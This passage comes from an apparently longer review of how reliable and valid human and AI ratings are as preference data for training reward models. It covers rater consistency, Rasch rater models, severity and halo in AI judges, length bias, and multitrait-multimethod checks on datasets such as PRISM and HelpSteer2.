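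The sample also contains only answers that had failed the consistency test, so the 57% can't be used to estimate how many PRISM ratings are non-attitudes. Kirk and colleagues had earlier examined 44 other cases, not selected for inconsistency, in which a person rated identical answers. The median difference between a person's ratings was one point and the mean was 5.8, compared with a mean of 35.4 when different people rated the same answer. The within-person figures probably understate the noise, because in nearly all 44 cases two models had given the same answer to one prompt and the rater could see both at once.

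The 44 inconsistent cases are also hard to interpret because some of the identical answers may have been shown together. After the opening turn, PRISM participants saw two answers from the same model side by side, and several of the quoted examples are replies to mid-conversation remarks, such as a user's thanks. A person who sees two identical answers at once might rate one lower just to separate them. Even ratings made at different times came from a single session of about an hour, so they are weak evidence about whether opinions last.

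### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent PluriHarms raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. They also report that more consistent raters gave higher harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and their mean rating. If so, a safety system trained on unstable ratings would be too permissive as well as noisy.

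For this analysis, however, the researchers measured inconsistency in a different way. They sorted prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm and computed, for each rater:

inconsistency ratio = variance of ratings within a theme / variance expected for random sets of that rater's prompts

This ratio measures how widely a person spreads scores across different prompts on one theme, with no repeated or reworded items. The dataset's designers deliberately varied how harmful those prompts were, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones can look less consistent than one who scores everything in the theme at 95.

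The scale's limits alone could produce the correlation with harm ratings. Suppose five prompts deserve scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the last three share a theme. A lenient rater gives exactly those scores. A strict rater adds 20 points to each but cannot go above 100, giving 40, 60, 80, 100 and 100. The ratio of within-theme variance to overall variance is 0.40 for the lenient rater and 0.20 for the strict one. The strict rater looks twice as consistent, though neither has made a random error, because the ceiling compresses the scores within the theme more than the scores overall. Dividing by each rater's own variance reduces this effect but does not remove it. It would take a reanalysis, or actual repeated ratings, to determine whether the effect explains the whole correlation.

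Consistent raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher than inconsistent ones, and the abstract describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering. But removing the inconsistent half of the raters moves the overall average by only half that difference, or about 6.6 points. To reach verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five people and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters changed 17 verdicts, and panels of only inconsistent raters changed 11.

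Seventeen prompts are 11% of the 150. Adding the two counts gives 28, or nearly 19%, so the published 18.6% may combine them. Either way, verdicts on borderline prompts will change whenever the panel changes, and PluriHarms has unusually many borderline prompts. Showing that inconsistency is responsible for the changes would require comparing these counts with the number of verdicts that change when half of the raters are dropped at random.

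### Inattention, better models and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items steadily, and because it varies with content and wording. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in their inconsistency ratio, so a developer could not simply screen out a careless group. But someone who passes an attention check can still misread a later item, and the researchers themselves blame carelessness for the high scores given to responses that only repeated the prompt.

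Another objection is that better statistical models could absorb the noise, for instance by estimating each rater's error rate. The researchers accept that such models exist but answer that the different kinds of response need different treatment. A model with one error term cannot distinguish a rater who has no view from one whose view depends on the wording. They add that the errors lean towards permissiveness, which a standard noise model handles badly. That lean comes from the inconsistency ratio, so the reactor prompts, where the wording shifted the average, support the reply better. No model can estimate a wording effect from data that contain only one wording, so someone must first collect repeat ratings with different wordings.

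The researchers suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example of a $5,000 project with 10,000 ratings, repeating 5% adds only $250. Fifteen to 20 repeats would be enough to spot someone who answers at random but too few to rank ordinary raters, because if a person truly repeats 80% of their choices, the estimate from 20 repeats has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The researchers leave open whether using repeats to filter or reweight labels would improve a reward model.

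### A changed mind or random error

A retest can mislead because of stable error, and also because people sometimes change their answers after thinking again. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied this second problem with a planned retest. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as years of life gained, time on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not recognize them.

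The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks and passed every attention check. On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers differed from their usual choice, depending on the comparison. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced. The Bradley-Terry model would predict this pattern, since choices between closely matched options are reversed more often. Because the sample excludes people who failed attention checks, the result also supports the argument that inattention cannot explain all the inconsistency.

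The researchers then looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients. The predictions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). The 153 participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable kept changing how much weight they gave each feature. Others relied more and more on the feature they considered most important.

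A person who ends up looking at only one feature may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, in which case the early answers are the better guide. Or the person may have worked out what matters, in which case the later ones are. The choices would look the same either way, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need to ask people for their reasons. Repeating questions within a session can narrow the possibilities, because a lasting change should cause more reversals between sessions than within one. But repeats cannot show whether the change was an improvement.

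Instability also affected models trained on the choices. Small networks fitted to individual participants made errors 16 percentage points more often for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one. No model can predict random choices, so this gap does not mean that the training failed. In three of four tests, however, errors for the unstable group also increased with the time since the training data was collected, which random error alone would not cause.

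Two weeks is short compared with how long a preference dataset may be used. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants in September 2025, almost two years after they first took part. The researchers showed them their 2023 statements about how AI should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is encouraging, but it was not a blind retest. People who see their old statement may endorse it out of politeness or a wish to seem consistent, and 46.8% chose to edit theirs, although the edits were small on average. Agreement with a general statement is also weak evidence that someone would give the same score to the same answer.

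Participants in the follow-up also talked with four new models and both rated and ranked them. Their ratings and rankings, made within minutes of each other, agreed on the favourite in only 68.8% of trials. That figure, rather than 100%, is a realistic ceiling for judging substitutes for human raters. When GPT-4o played the part of each participant and read the same conversations, it picked that person's favourite 40.1% of the time.

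The 2023 ratings still partly predicted what people chose in 2025. Two of the four models had been trained on the 2023 PRISM data, one on everyone's ratings pooled together and one adjusted to each individual. Shown one answer from each model, participants chose the pooled version 28.5% of the time and the personal version 31.8%, compared with 22.0% for the model without this training.

Part of that was a preference for longer answers. In the original data, an extra 100 characters was associated with about 2.7 more points, and in the follow-up it raised the odds that a person would choose an opening answer by a factor of 1.57. The trained models also wrote longer answers. Once the researchers adjusted for length, much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared, while the personal model kept a smaller one. The preference for longer answers had lasted almost two years, so it would have counted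 as reliable in a retest.

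## Rater models: separating the judge from the response

Retests check raters one at a time, but most preference datasets pool labels from many people, who may differ in how harsh they are or what they care about. If a strict rater gives response A a 4 and a lenient rater gives response B a 5, the scores do not show which response is better.

Test makers handle this with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that explain each answer by an unobserved trait of the person and the properties of the question. In the Rasch model, the simplest of them, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989, adds the rater. For a rater who scores a response on several criteria, it is:

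log [P(rating k) / P(rating k − 1)] = θ − ρ − δ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the response and ρ is the severity of the rater. The model includes the difficulty of the criterion, δ, because high marks may be harder to earn for accuracy than for fluency. The threshold τₖ is the extra difficulty of getting from rating k − 1 to rating k. All four are in logits (units of log-odds).

Take a scale with only two ratings, pass and fail, and a single criterion, with δ and τ both zero. A group of strict raters, each with a severity of 1, passes response A 45% of the time. A group of lenient raters, each with a severity of −1, passes response B 60% of the time, so B has the better record. The log-odds of a pass are log(0.45/0.55) = −0.20 for A and log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for B. Adding each group's severity back gives:

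θ(A) = −0.20 + 1 = 0.80
θ(B) = 0.41 − 1 = −0.59

A is now ahead. The model predicts that a rater of average severity would pass A 69% of the time and B only 36%.

Rater severity has to be estimated from responses that both the strict and the lenient raters judged. The strict raters would pass a response of average quality 27% of the time and the lenient raters would pass the same response 73% of the time, which reveals the two-logit gap between them. Without any overlap, low marks from one group could mean harsh raters or bad responses, and there is no way to tell which from the ratings.

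### Severity in OpenAI's summarization ratings

OpenAI's early work on summarization with human feedback produced a public set of ratings that suits this model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) analysed 6,312 of them in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, but also human writers and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences. OpenAI collected these ratings to evaluate finished models, and trained its reward model on separate pairwise labels.

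Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also kept to the middle of the scale (centrality), which the model detects by estimating separate thresholds for each rater. Much of this was not visible in simple agreement figures. Two raters gave a summary the same accuracy score 68.5% of the time, but most raters gave so many sevens that they would often have matched by chance. Weighted kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.50.

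Correcting for the raters changed the ranking of the sources. T5, a model trained without human feedback, led the language models by raw average, and the best model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two human-feedback models ranked above everything else, including the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report the corrections only as changes in rank because raw averages and logits are on different scales.

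There are two reasons to doubt this reshuffle. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they handled, so every source should have had much the same mix of strict and lenient raters, and a consistently strict rater would have lowered every source's scores equally. The researchers also could not estimate a joint model that included the source, so they fitted each source separately. Separate fits do not necessarily share a zero point, so a source could rise or fall because of where its fit put the zero. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the analysis a proof of concept. The profiles of individual raters look more useful, because a developer could retrain the rater who avoids both ends of the scale.

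### What remains in pairwise labels

When one rater compares two responses, the rater's severity shifts both scores by the same constant, so it cancels in r(A) − r(B). A harsh rater who dislikes both responses still has to pick one. Developers who collect only pairwise labels can therefore ignore constant severity, but it matters to those who fit a reward model to ratings or rubric scores, especially if different raters scored the responses.

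Other differences between raters do not cancel. One way to write them is:

log-odds that rater j picks A = aⱼ[r(A) − r(B)] + bⱼs + wⱼ[x(A) − x(B)]

The number aⱼ measures how consistently the rater follows the rewards, and is zero for a rater who guesses. Position bias is bⱼ, and s is 1 if A appears first and −1 if it appears second. The last term covers a feature x, such as length, that this rater values more or less than others do. With a position bias of 0.5, a consistent rater picks the first of two equal responses 62% of the time. Randomizing the order stops the bias from favouring either response, though it leaves some extra noise in the labels.

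Published models estimate some of these terms. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes Crowd-BT, a 2013 extension of Bradley-Terry that treats each worker as a mixture of two raters, one who follows the rewards and one who follows them in reverse. If the mixture is even, the worker's labels are random. A worker who mostly follows the reversed rewards may have misread the instructions, and the model can make use of those labels by flipping them. A related model, FactorBT, includes known irrelevant influences, such as a response's position on the screen, but it can correct only for influences that someone recorded.

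Differences in what raters value are harder to handle. Suppose half the raters always choose the longer of two responses and the other half always choose the shorter one. The pooled labels split 50–50 and the fitted rewards are equal, as if everyone had guessed. *PEBS* (2026) points out that pooling fits an average rater who may correspond to no actual annotator. Its method adjusts the reward model's scores for each rater and pulls those adjustments towards the group's average, which requires a dataset that records who made each judgement. Without further information, the mix of preferences may be impossible to recover. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise preferences alone cannot identify the mix in a varied population, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

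### How much disagreement is noise

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreement in two public preference datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences for about 12,000 pairs from the differences in scores. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had recorded ties or slight preferences. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response was strongly preferred by at least one annotator.

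Disagreement alone is weak evidence of different tastes. If four people have identical tastes and each independently picks the better response 75% of the time, they will still disagree on 68% of pairs. The researchers therefore looked for the causes of disagreement, drawing up ten categories from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

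| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In one pair, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53, and people could reasonably want either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors of this kind influence more than 75% of the disagreements, so developers should not treat disagreement as simple noise.

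This shows that most disagreements have a plausible explanation, but not that the annotators would stand by their choices. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and their classifications agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Repeated labels would be a better test.

Reward models trained on these datasets produced nearly as large a score gap between two responses when annotators were divided as when they agreed. The researchers trained their models from Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024. For one that predicted HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed and 1.34 points when they had strong preferences in both directions. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the rewards more moderate for both divided and agreed pairs. A reward model that predicted a distribution of scores was better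 at identifying the divided pairs. Whether a developer needs such a model depends on whether the annotators are meant to apply company policy or record the public's attitudes.

### AI judges as raters

AI judges can score thousands of responses repeatedly, so every judge can rate every response, which makes rater effects easier to separate than in most human data. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. The dataset's creators had built its scale with a Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, and estimated only the severity and thresholds of nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

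All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median human did. The gap also varied by question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity implied. The models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than expected but were mostly less likely than expected to rate a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide. In a rubric for rewards, such differences would change how much each criterion affects the total, and they would not cancel out when a developer compares two responses.

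Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose a more hateful rating, cutting the odds by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. These four also scored lowest on a general index of capability. Some rating scales failed. In a scale fitted to the AI ratings alone, the thresholds for violence were out of order, so a higher category did not consistently require a more violent comment. The models still agreed well with one another on the violence question (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement).

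Essay marking is closer to scoring a chatbot's answers. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges score 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian university entrance examination, and 11 of them score 1,400 English school essays. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 below, but all 12 correlated with the human scores about equally well, between 0.47 and 0.56. Marking every essay 100 points lower doesn't change a judge's correlation, so a developer who selects judges by correlation will not notice differences in severity like these. On the English essays, two trained human raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges spanned 15–33%. Comparing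 the extremes of a large panel with a single human pair exaggerates the contrast, but on a matched measure of spread the AI judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the human raters.

Generalizability theory can show which of these differences matter. It divides the variance in scores among its sources, then predicts how reliable the scores would be with more judges or repeats. Sunkavalli's figures for the Brazilian essays are below, along with how each source affects one judge's comparison of two essays on the same topic.

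| Source of variance | Share | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on a topic | 56.7% | What the judge should detect |
| Judge's overall severity | 16.7% | Cancels |
| Judge's reaction to a particular essay | 14.3% | Can change the order |
| Variation between repeated scores | 7.8% | Can change the order |
| Topic | 3.5% | Cancels |
| Judge's severity on a particular topic | 1.0% | Cancels |

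For ranking essays on one topic, the reliability of a single score is 56.7/(56.7 + 14.3 + 7.8), or 0.72. Averaging three scores from the same judge divides only the 7.8 by three and raises reliability to 0.77. Averaging one score from each of three judges divides both the 14.3 and the 7.8 by three, which raises reliability to 0.88 with the same number of calls. If the developer cares about absolute scores, for instance to keep every response above a cut-off, severity also counts as error, and the reliability of a single score falls to 0.59.

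Severity also changes when a company updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 had, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. All five version changes in the study shifted scores by more than chance would explain. If a developer scored early responses with one version and later ones with the next, the reward model could learn to prefer whatever distinguishes the two batches. Subtracting the average shift only partly fixes this, because agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five cases. Correcting each judge's average severity with 100 human-scored essays reduced the typical error only from 191 points to 160.

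Rubrics are exposed to another rater effect. Halo is the tendency of one overall impression to colour ratings that are supposed to be separate. A judge who likes an essay may mark its grammar, argument and organization up together, and a rubric that adds the three scores then counts one impression three times. To measure halo, Sunkavalli took the part of each score that the many-facet Rasch model left unexplained and correlated it across criteria. The planned comparison suggested that AI judges show more halo than people, but the people and the judges had marked different essays with different rubrics. When both marked the same essays with the same rubric, the direction reversed:

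| English essay set | Median AI judge's halo | Two human raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Sunkavalli added the second comparison after seeing the result of the first and considers the question open. Asking six of the cheaper judges to score each criterion in a separate call worked better, roughly halving their median halo from 0.31 to 0.16.

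A judge can also rank responses much as people do but be unreliable on different cases than they are. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to the ratings that eight people and 17 open-weight AI judges gave 1,600 news summaries. It then calculated "residual hardness", the average distance between a summary's ratings on one criterion and the ratings the model predicted. The human and AI estimates of summary quality correlated at 0.372, but their residual hardness correlated at only 0.145.

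The mismatch was greatest for consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source. About 75% of these cases were hard for the AI judges, meaning above their median difficulty across all criteria, compared with 51% for people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the AI judges and 57% for people. Spot checks chosen from cases that people find difficult would therefore miss many of the judges' problems. The correlation of 0.145 may be too low, however, because averaging eight people's deviations gives a noisy measure, and noise weakens correlations. The judges were also small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, although using only the larger ones did not raise the correlation.

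### When a reliability figure describes the responses

Choosing a judge by its reliability is hard. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI judges on several sets of criteria, including the five that HelpSteer2's annotators used. They checked whether each judge's scores stayed consistent when they introduced typos, line breaks and synonyms into the judging prompt. They also estimated what share of the variance in each judge's quality estimates reflected real differences between responses. They required a share of at least 0.7 and considered a model below that basically unfit for judging. For helpfulness, GPT-4o reached 0.84 and GPT-4o mini 0.67. No judge met both standards on every criterion.

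Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that such a reliability figure also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If the responses are about equally good, even an excellent judge will have low reliability, because there is little real difference to detect. The seven judges scored the same responses, so comparing their reliabilities with one another is safer than applying a fixed cut-off.

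To demonstrate the problem, Zhu used short science answers whose correct marks were known in advance. Each answer contained a random selection from a checklist of ten facts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each fact as present or absent. In the 180 answers it marked in a usable format, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. The Kuder-Richardson coefficient (KR-20), a standard reliability figure for yes-or-no items, was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct marks.

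KR-20 is high when responses that satisfy one item also tend to satisfy the others. Zhu chose the facts at random, so the items had an average correlation of only 0.098. Ten such items give a coefficient of about 10 × 0.098/(1 + 9 × 0.098) = 0.52 even with no marking errors, so a perfect marker would have looked no more reliable than the judge. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

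The judge's actual errors are more informative because they show that it is too generous. It credited 10.4% of the facts that were missing and overlooked only 0.1% of those that were present. Measuring these errors requires an answer key, which a developer can build for planted facts but not for helpfulness in general. When there is no key, Zhu recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions and measuring how much the scores change.

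The estimates from a rater model can also be wrong. IRT software was designed for tests with many human test-takers and relatively few questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated AI benchmarks, which have few models, many questions, and abilities that may fall into clusters. They compared four estimation methods across 18,000 conditions. The classical methods could become too slow or demanding to run on large benchmarks, while the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and question parameters when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed. The simulated models were taking the test rather than marking it, but panels of AI judges are similar in size, and several of Sunkavalli's 12 judges were versions of the same model, so estimates from such panels call for the same caution.

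### Errors that every rater shares

No amount of data would let a rater model find a bias that all the raters have. Suppose every rater adds a bonus c for each unit of a response's length L. The log-odds of a higher rating become:

(θ + cL) − ρ − δ − τₖ

The model can estimate only the sum in brackets, so its estimate of the response's quality is θ + cL. The fit is as good as before, and no rater stands out. This can happen even if the raters don't share a fixed taste. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers changes in raters' states while they work, which could distort many raters' labels in the same direction if those raters work under the same conditions.

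*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) uses a simulation to show that a bias shared by all the judges can be hard to detect. Kishore generated scores for 120 short pieces of writing from three simulated AI judges, each with four versions of the instructions, and made all the judges reward length. Repeated scores from one judge under one set of instructions agreed at about 0.93. Under generalizability theory, a single score had a reliability of only 0.74 when differences between judges and instructions counted as error, and averaging over all the judges and instructions raised it to 0.93. The averaged scores also correlated at 0.88 with simulated human ratings and had almost the same mean.

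All of these figures looked good, and none revealed the length bias. The bias had even improved the reliability, because the extra variance it created counted as real differences between the pieces. Kishore found the bias by subtracting the human scores from the AI scores and checking whether the difference rose with length. It rose by 0.23 points, on a scale of 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length. The check worked because the simulated humans did not reward length. Real annotators often do, and if the human scores had included the same length bonus as the AI scores, the subtraction would have cancelled it out.

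## Convergent and discriminant evidence

To find a bias that all the raters share, a developer needs a different kind of measure. Psychologists therefore look for convergent evidence, which is agreement between different kinds of measures of the same construct, such as human ratings of a program's correctness and the results of running it. They also look for discriminant evidence, which is low correlation between measures of constructs that are supposed to differ. If a "correctness" score rises as much for warmth as for correctness, it is mislabeled, even if it agrees with other scores of the same kind.

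### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske put both kinds of evidence into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. To fill it in, a researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every measure with every other.

In this invented example, people rate a set of responses for correctness and warmth, and a reward model with two outputs scores the same responses for the same traits:

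| | Human: correctness | Human: warmth | Reward: correctness | Reward: warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: correctness | 0.85 | | | |
| Human: warmth | 0.70 | 0.85 | | |
| Reward: correctness | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.85 | |
| Reward: warmth | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The diagonal of the correlation matrix holds the reliability of each measure. Developers could estimate the reliability of the human ratings by having a second panel rate the same responses. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so estimating its reliability requires comparing its scores with those of a second model trained on fresh labels.

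Scores for the same trait correlate at 0.45 across the two methods, which is some convergent evidence. But correctness and warmth correlate at 0.70 when the same method measures both. The raters' warmth scores therefore predict their correctness scores better than the reward model's correctness scores do.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's main criteria. The reliabilities should be the highest figures in the table. Correlations between different methods measuring the same trait should be higher than correlations between different traits, whether those traits are measured by different methods or by the same one. The example fails only the comparison with different traits measured by the same method. Campbell and Fiske set no exact size for the same-trait correlations, but they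 wrote that these should be "significantly different from zero and sufficiently large" (quoted in *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes*, 2010).

A simple model shows how much the method contributes. Assume that each score adds up four independent parts: general quality, something specific to the trait, something specific to the method, and random error. If each part has the same variance in all four measures, then:

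general quality = 0.30 (different traits, different methods)
general quality + trait = 0.45 (same trait, different methods)
general quality + method = 0.70 (different traits, same method)

The method accounts for 40% of the variance in each score, the specific trait for 15%, and random error for 15%. A real link between correctness and warmth could explain only part of the pattern. Even if the two always went together, general quality could account for at most 0.45 of the 0.70 correlation, and the method would still contribute 0.25.

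Nobody appears to have published a full matrix of this kind for a reward model. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose one for evaluating language models and sort nine existing metrics into it. However, they give each trait its own methods, so their table can't be used to compare different traits under one method, which is the comparison that exposed the problem in the example. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses real data, correlating 25 models' scores on a new questionnaire with their scores on a standard human personality inventory. Both are questionnaires, so a model's habit of agreeing with statements could affect both. The study also compares questionnaire scores with ratings of 2,500 responses, which is a better test because the methods differ, and it found a gap between the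 two.

### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2

Public preference data can fill in parts of the matrix. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response on five attributes, which gives several traits under one method. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report how each attribute correlates with helpfulness and how well annotators agreed on it:

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) |
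|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The 0.94 correlation between helpfulness and correctness could mean that annotators failed to separate the two, or that they really go together. Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. In the original HelpSteer dataset, whose responses came from a weaker model, helpfulness correlated with correctness at 0.85 and with coherence at 0.63. Nearly all the newer responses are coherent, so helpfulness may now depend more on factual accuracy. Answers full of mistakes are also unlikely to be helpful.

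The observed correlation of 0.94 is still suspiciously high. Weighted kappa roughly estimates the reliability of one annotator's score. Averaging three annotators' scores would raise a reliability of 0.79 to 3 × 0.79/(1 + 2 × 0.79), or 0.92. By the attenuation formula, even two identical qualities would then correlate at only about 0.92 if annotators' errors on one rating were unrelated to their errors on the other. With single ratings, the limit would be 0.79. The observed correlation exceeds both limits, so the errors are probably related, which could be a sign of halo. But the excess over 0.92 is small and kappa is an imperfect estimate of reliability, so this comparison doesn't prove that the errors are related.

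The low figures for complexity and verbosity show that annotators could tell some attributes apart, but they don't remove the suspicion. Someone who likes an answer has a reason to call it correct but no particular reason to call it complex or verbose, because those words describe a response without praising it.

A developer could find out why the ratings overlap by having different people rate the two attributes and by adding responses that separate them, such as an accurate answer to the wrong question. *AI Assisted Economics Measurement From Survey* (2026), a study of public employees' pension choices, offers another test. It treats high correlations between supposedly distinct constructs as a sign of contamination, then checks whether each construct adds information that the others lack. Here, the correctness rating would have to predict the result of an independent fact-check better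 than the helpfulness rating alone. Until someone runs such tests, the cause of the overlap is uncertain, but whatever the cause, a reward model fitted to these ratings has few examples from which it could learn the difference between correctness and helpfulness.

### What people say they value and what they reward

People's stated preference for factual answers and their ratings of actual answers are two measures of the same priority, so they should converge. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using the PRISM dataset, whose participants stated their priorities before rating several models' answers to their own prompts. The analysis covers 1,396 people, 29,347 responses from 21 models, and seven attributes: factuality, helpfulness, safety, fluency, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the person's own values.

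The researchers compared responses to the same prompt, using a model of roughly this form:

rating = conversation's baseline + Σ (βₖ + γₖSₖ)xₖ + error

Here xₖ is how much of attribute k a response has, and βₖ is the average weight people give it. Sₖ is how highly a person ranks that attribute relative to the other six. If γₖ is positive, people who say they care more about an attribute also reward it more. The full model also controls for which language model wrote the response and where the response appeared on the screen.

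The result depended on how the researchers measured xₖ. They tried three ways, shown here for factuality:

| Representation | How a response gets its factuality score | Mean γ over all seven attributes (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Numbers and mid-sentence capitalized words per 100 words | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Lens composite | Twelve text features, weighted by how well they predict perceived factuality | 0.33 (0.14) |
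| Aggregate profile | Other participants' average rating of the factuality of responses from the same model | 0.85 (0.23) |

The researchers' planned main analysis tested only the text proxies against stated priorities and found no detectable link. With the aggregate profiles, people who ranked an attribute highly did favour models that other participants considered strong on it, though the effect is modest compared with the typical 52-point range of ratings within a conversation. Taken alone, the first result would suggest that people do not know what they want.

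Most of the text proxies had themselves failed a convergent test. The density of numbers and names had almost no association with perceived factuality (a standardized coefficient of 0.01), and the number of cautionary phrases had none with perceived safety (−0.01). Length was more strongly associated with perceived factuality (0.09), and lists and headings were associated with perceived helpfulness (0.07). A participant who values facts may therefore reward a long answer because it looks factual.

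Length also had the strongest association with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers about being an AI were associated with 2.14 fewer points. Adding the seven text proxies to the model raised the share of variation it explained from 19.5% to 22.6%. Adding the five features that the survey never asked about, instead of the proxies, raised it to 23.1%. These associations don't show that length itself raised the ratings, because longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted.

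The aggregate profiles correlated at 0.92 on average across models, so people might simply have preferred the better models. As a discriminant check, Chen and colleagues paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute, such as the importance of safety with perceived creativity. The mean γ, which was 0.93 when they analysed the profiles separately, fell to −0.06 with the mismatched pairs. When they removed the quality common to all seven profiles, a smaller link remained (0.29), which suggests that stated priorities carried some information about particular attributes.

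Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak or uneven link, and more than one may be right. One is that people lack insight into their own judgements, in which case the link should stay weak however well researchers measure the attributes. The profile result counts against a strong version of this view. Another is that the text proxies measured the wrong things, in which case the link should grow as the measures get closer to what people perceive. The estimates do rise from the text proxies to the lens composites to the profiles, but only the difference between the proxies and the profiles is statistically clear.

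The profiles may also have done better because averaging over many people removes noise. They were fairly repeatable across two halves of the raters (correlations of 0.35 to 0.83), whereas the lens composites predicted new participants' perceptions poorly (0.01 to 0.12). Noise of that size could hide a real link. The remaining explanation is context. People gave length more weight when they wrote longer prompts or discussed controversial topics, and a single stated priority cannot represent such changes.

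Another limitation is that the profiles give every response from one model the same score. They show that people who value factuality favour models that others find factual, but not that these people can spot the more factual of two responses.

More concrete statements better predicted the weight on length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments on other conversations gave length less weight, even when the researchers used only earlier conversations. Adding participants' relative priorities among the seven attributes did not detectably improve that prediction. The size of the effect is uncertain because the rules for finding such requests caught only about a fifth of them.

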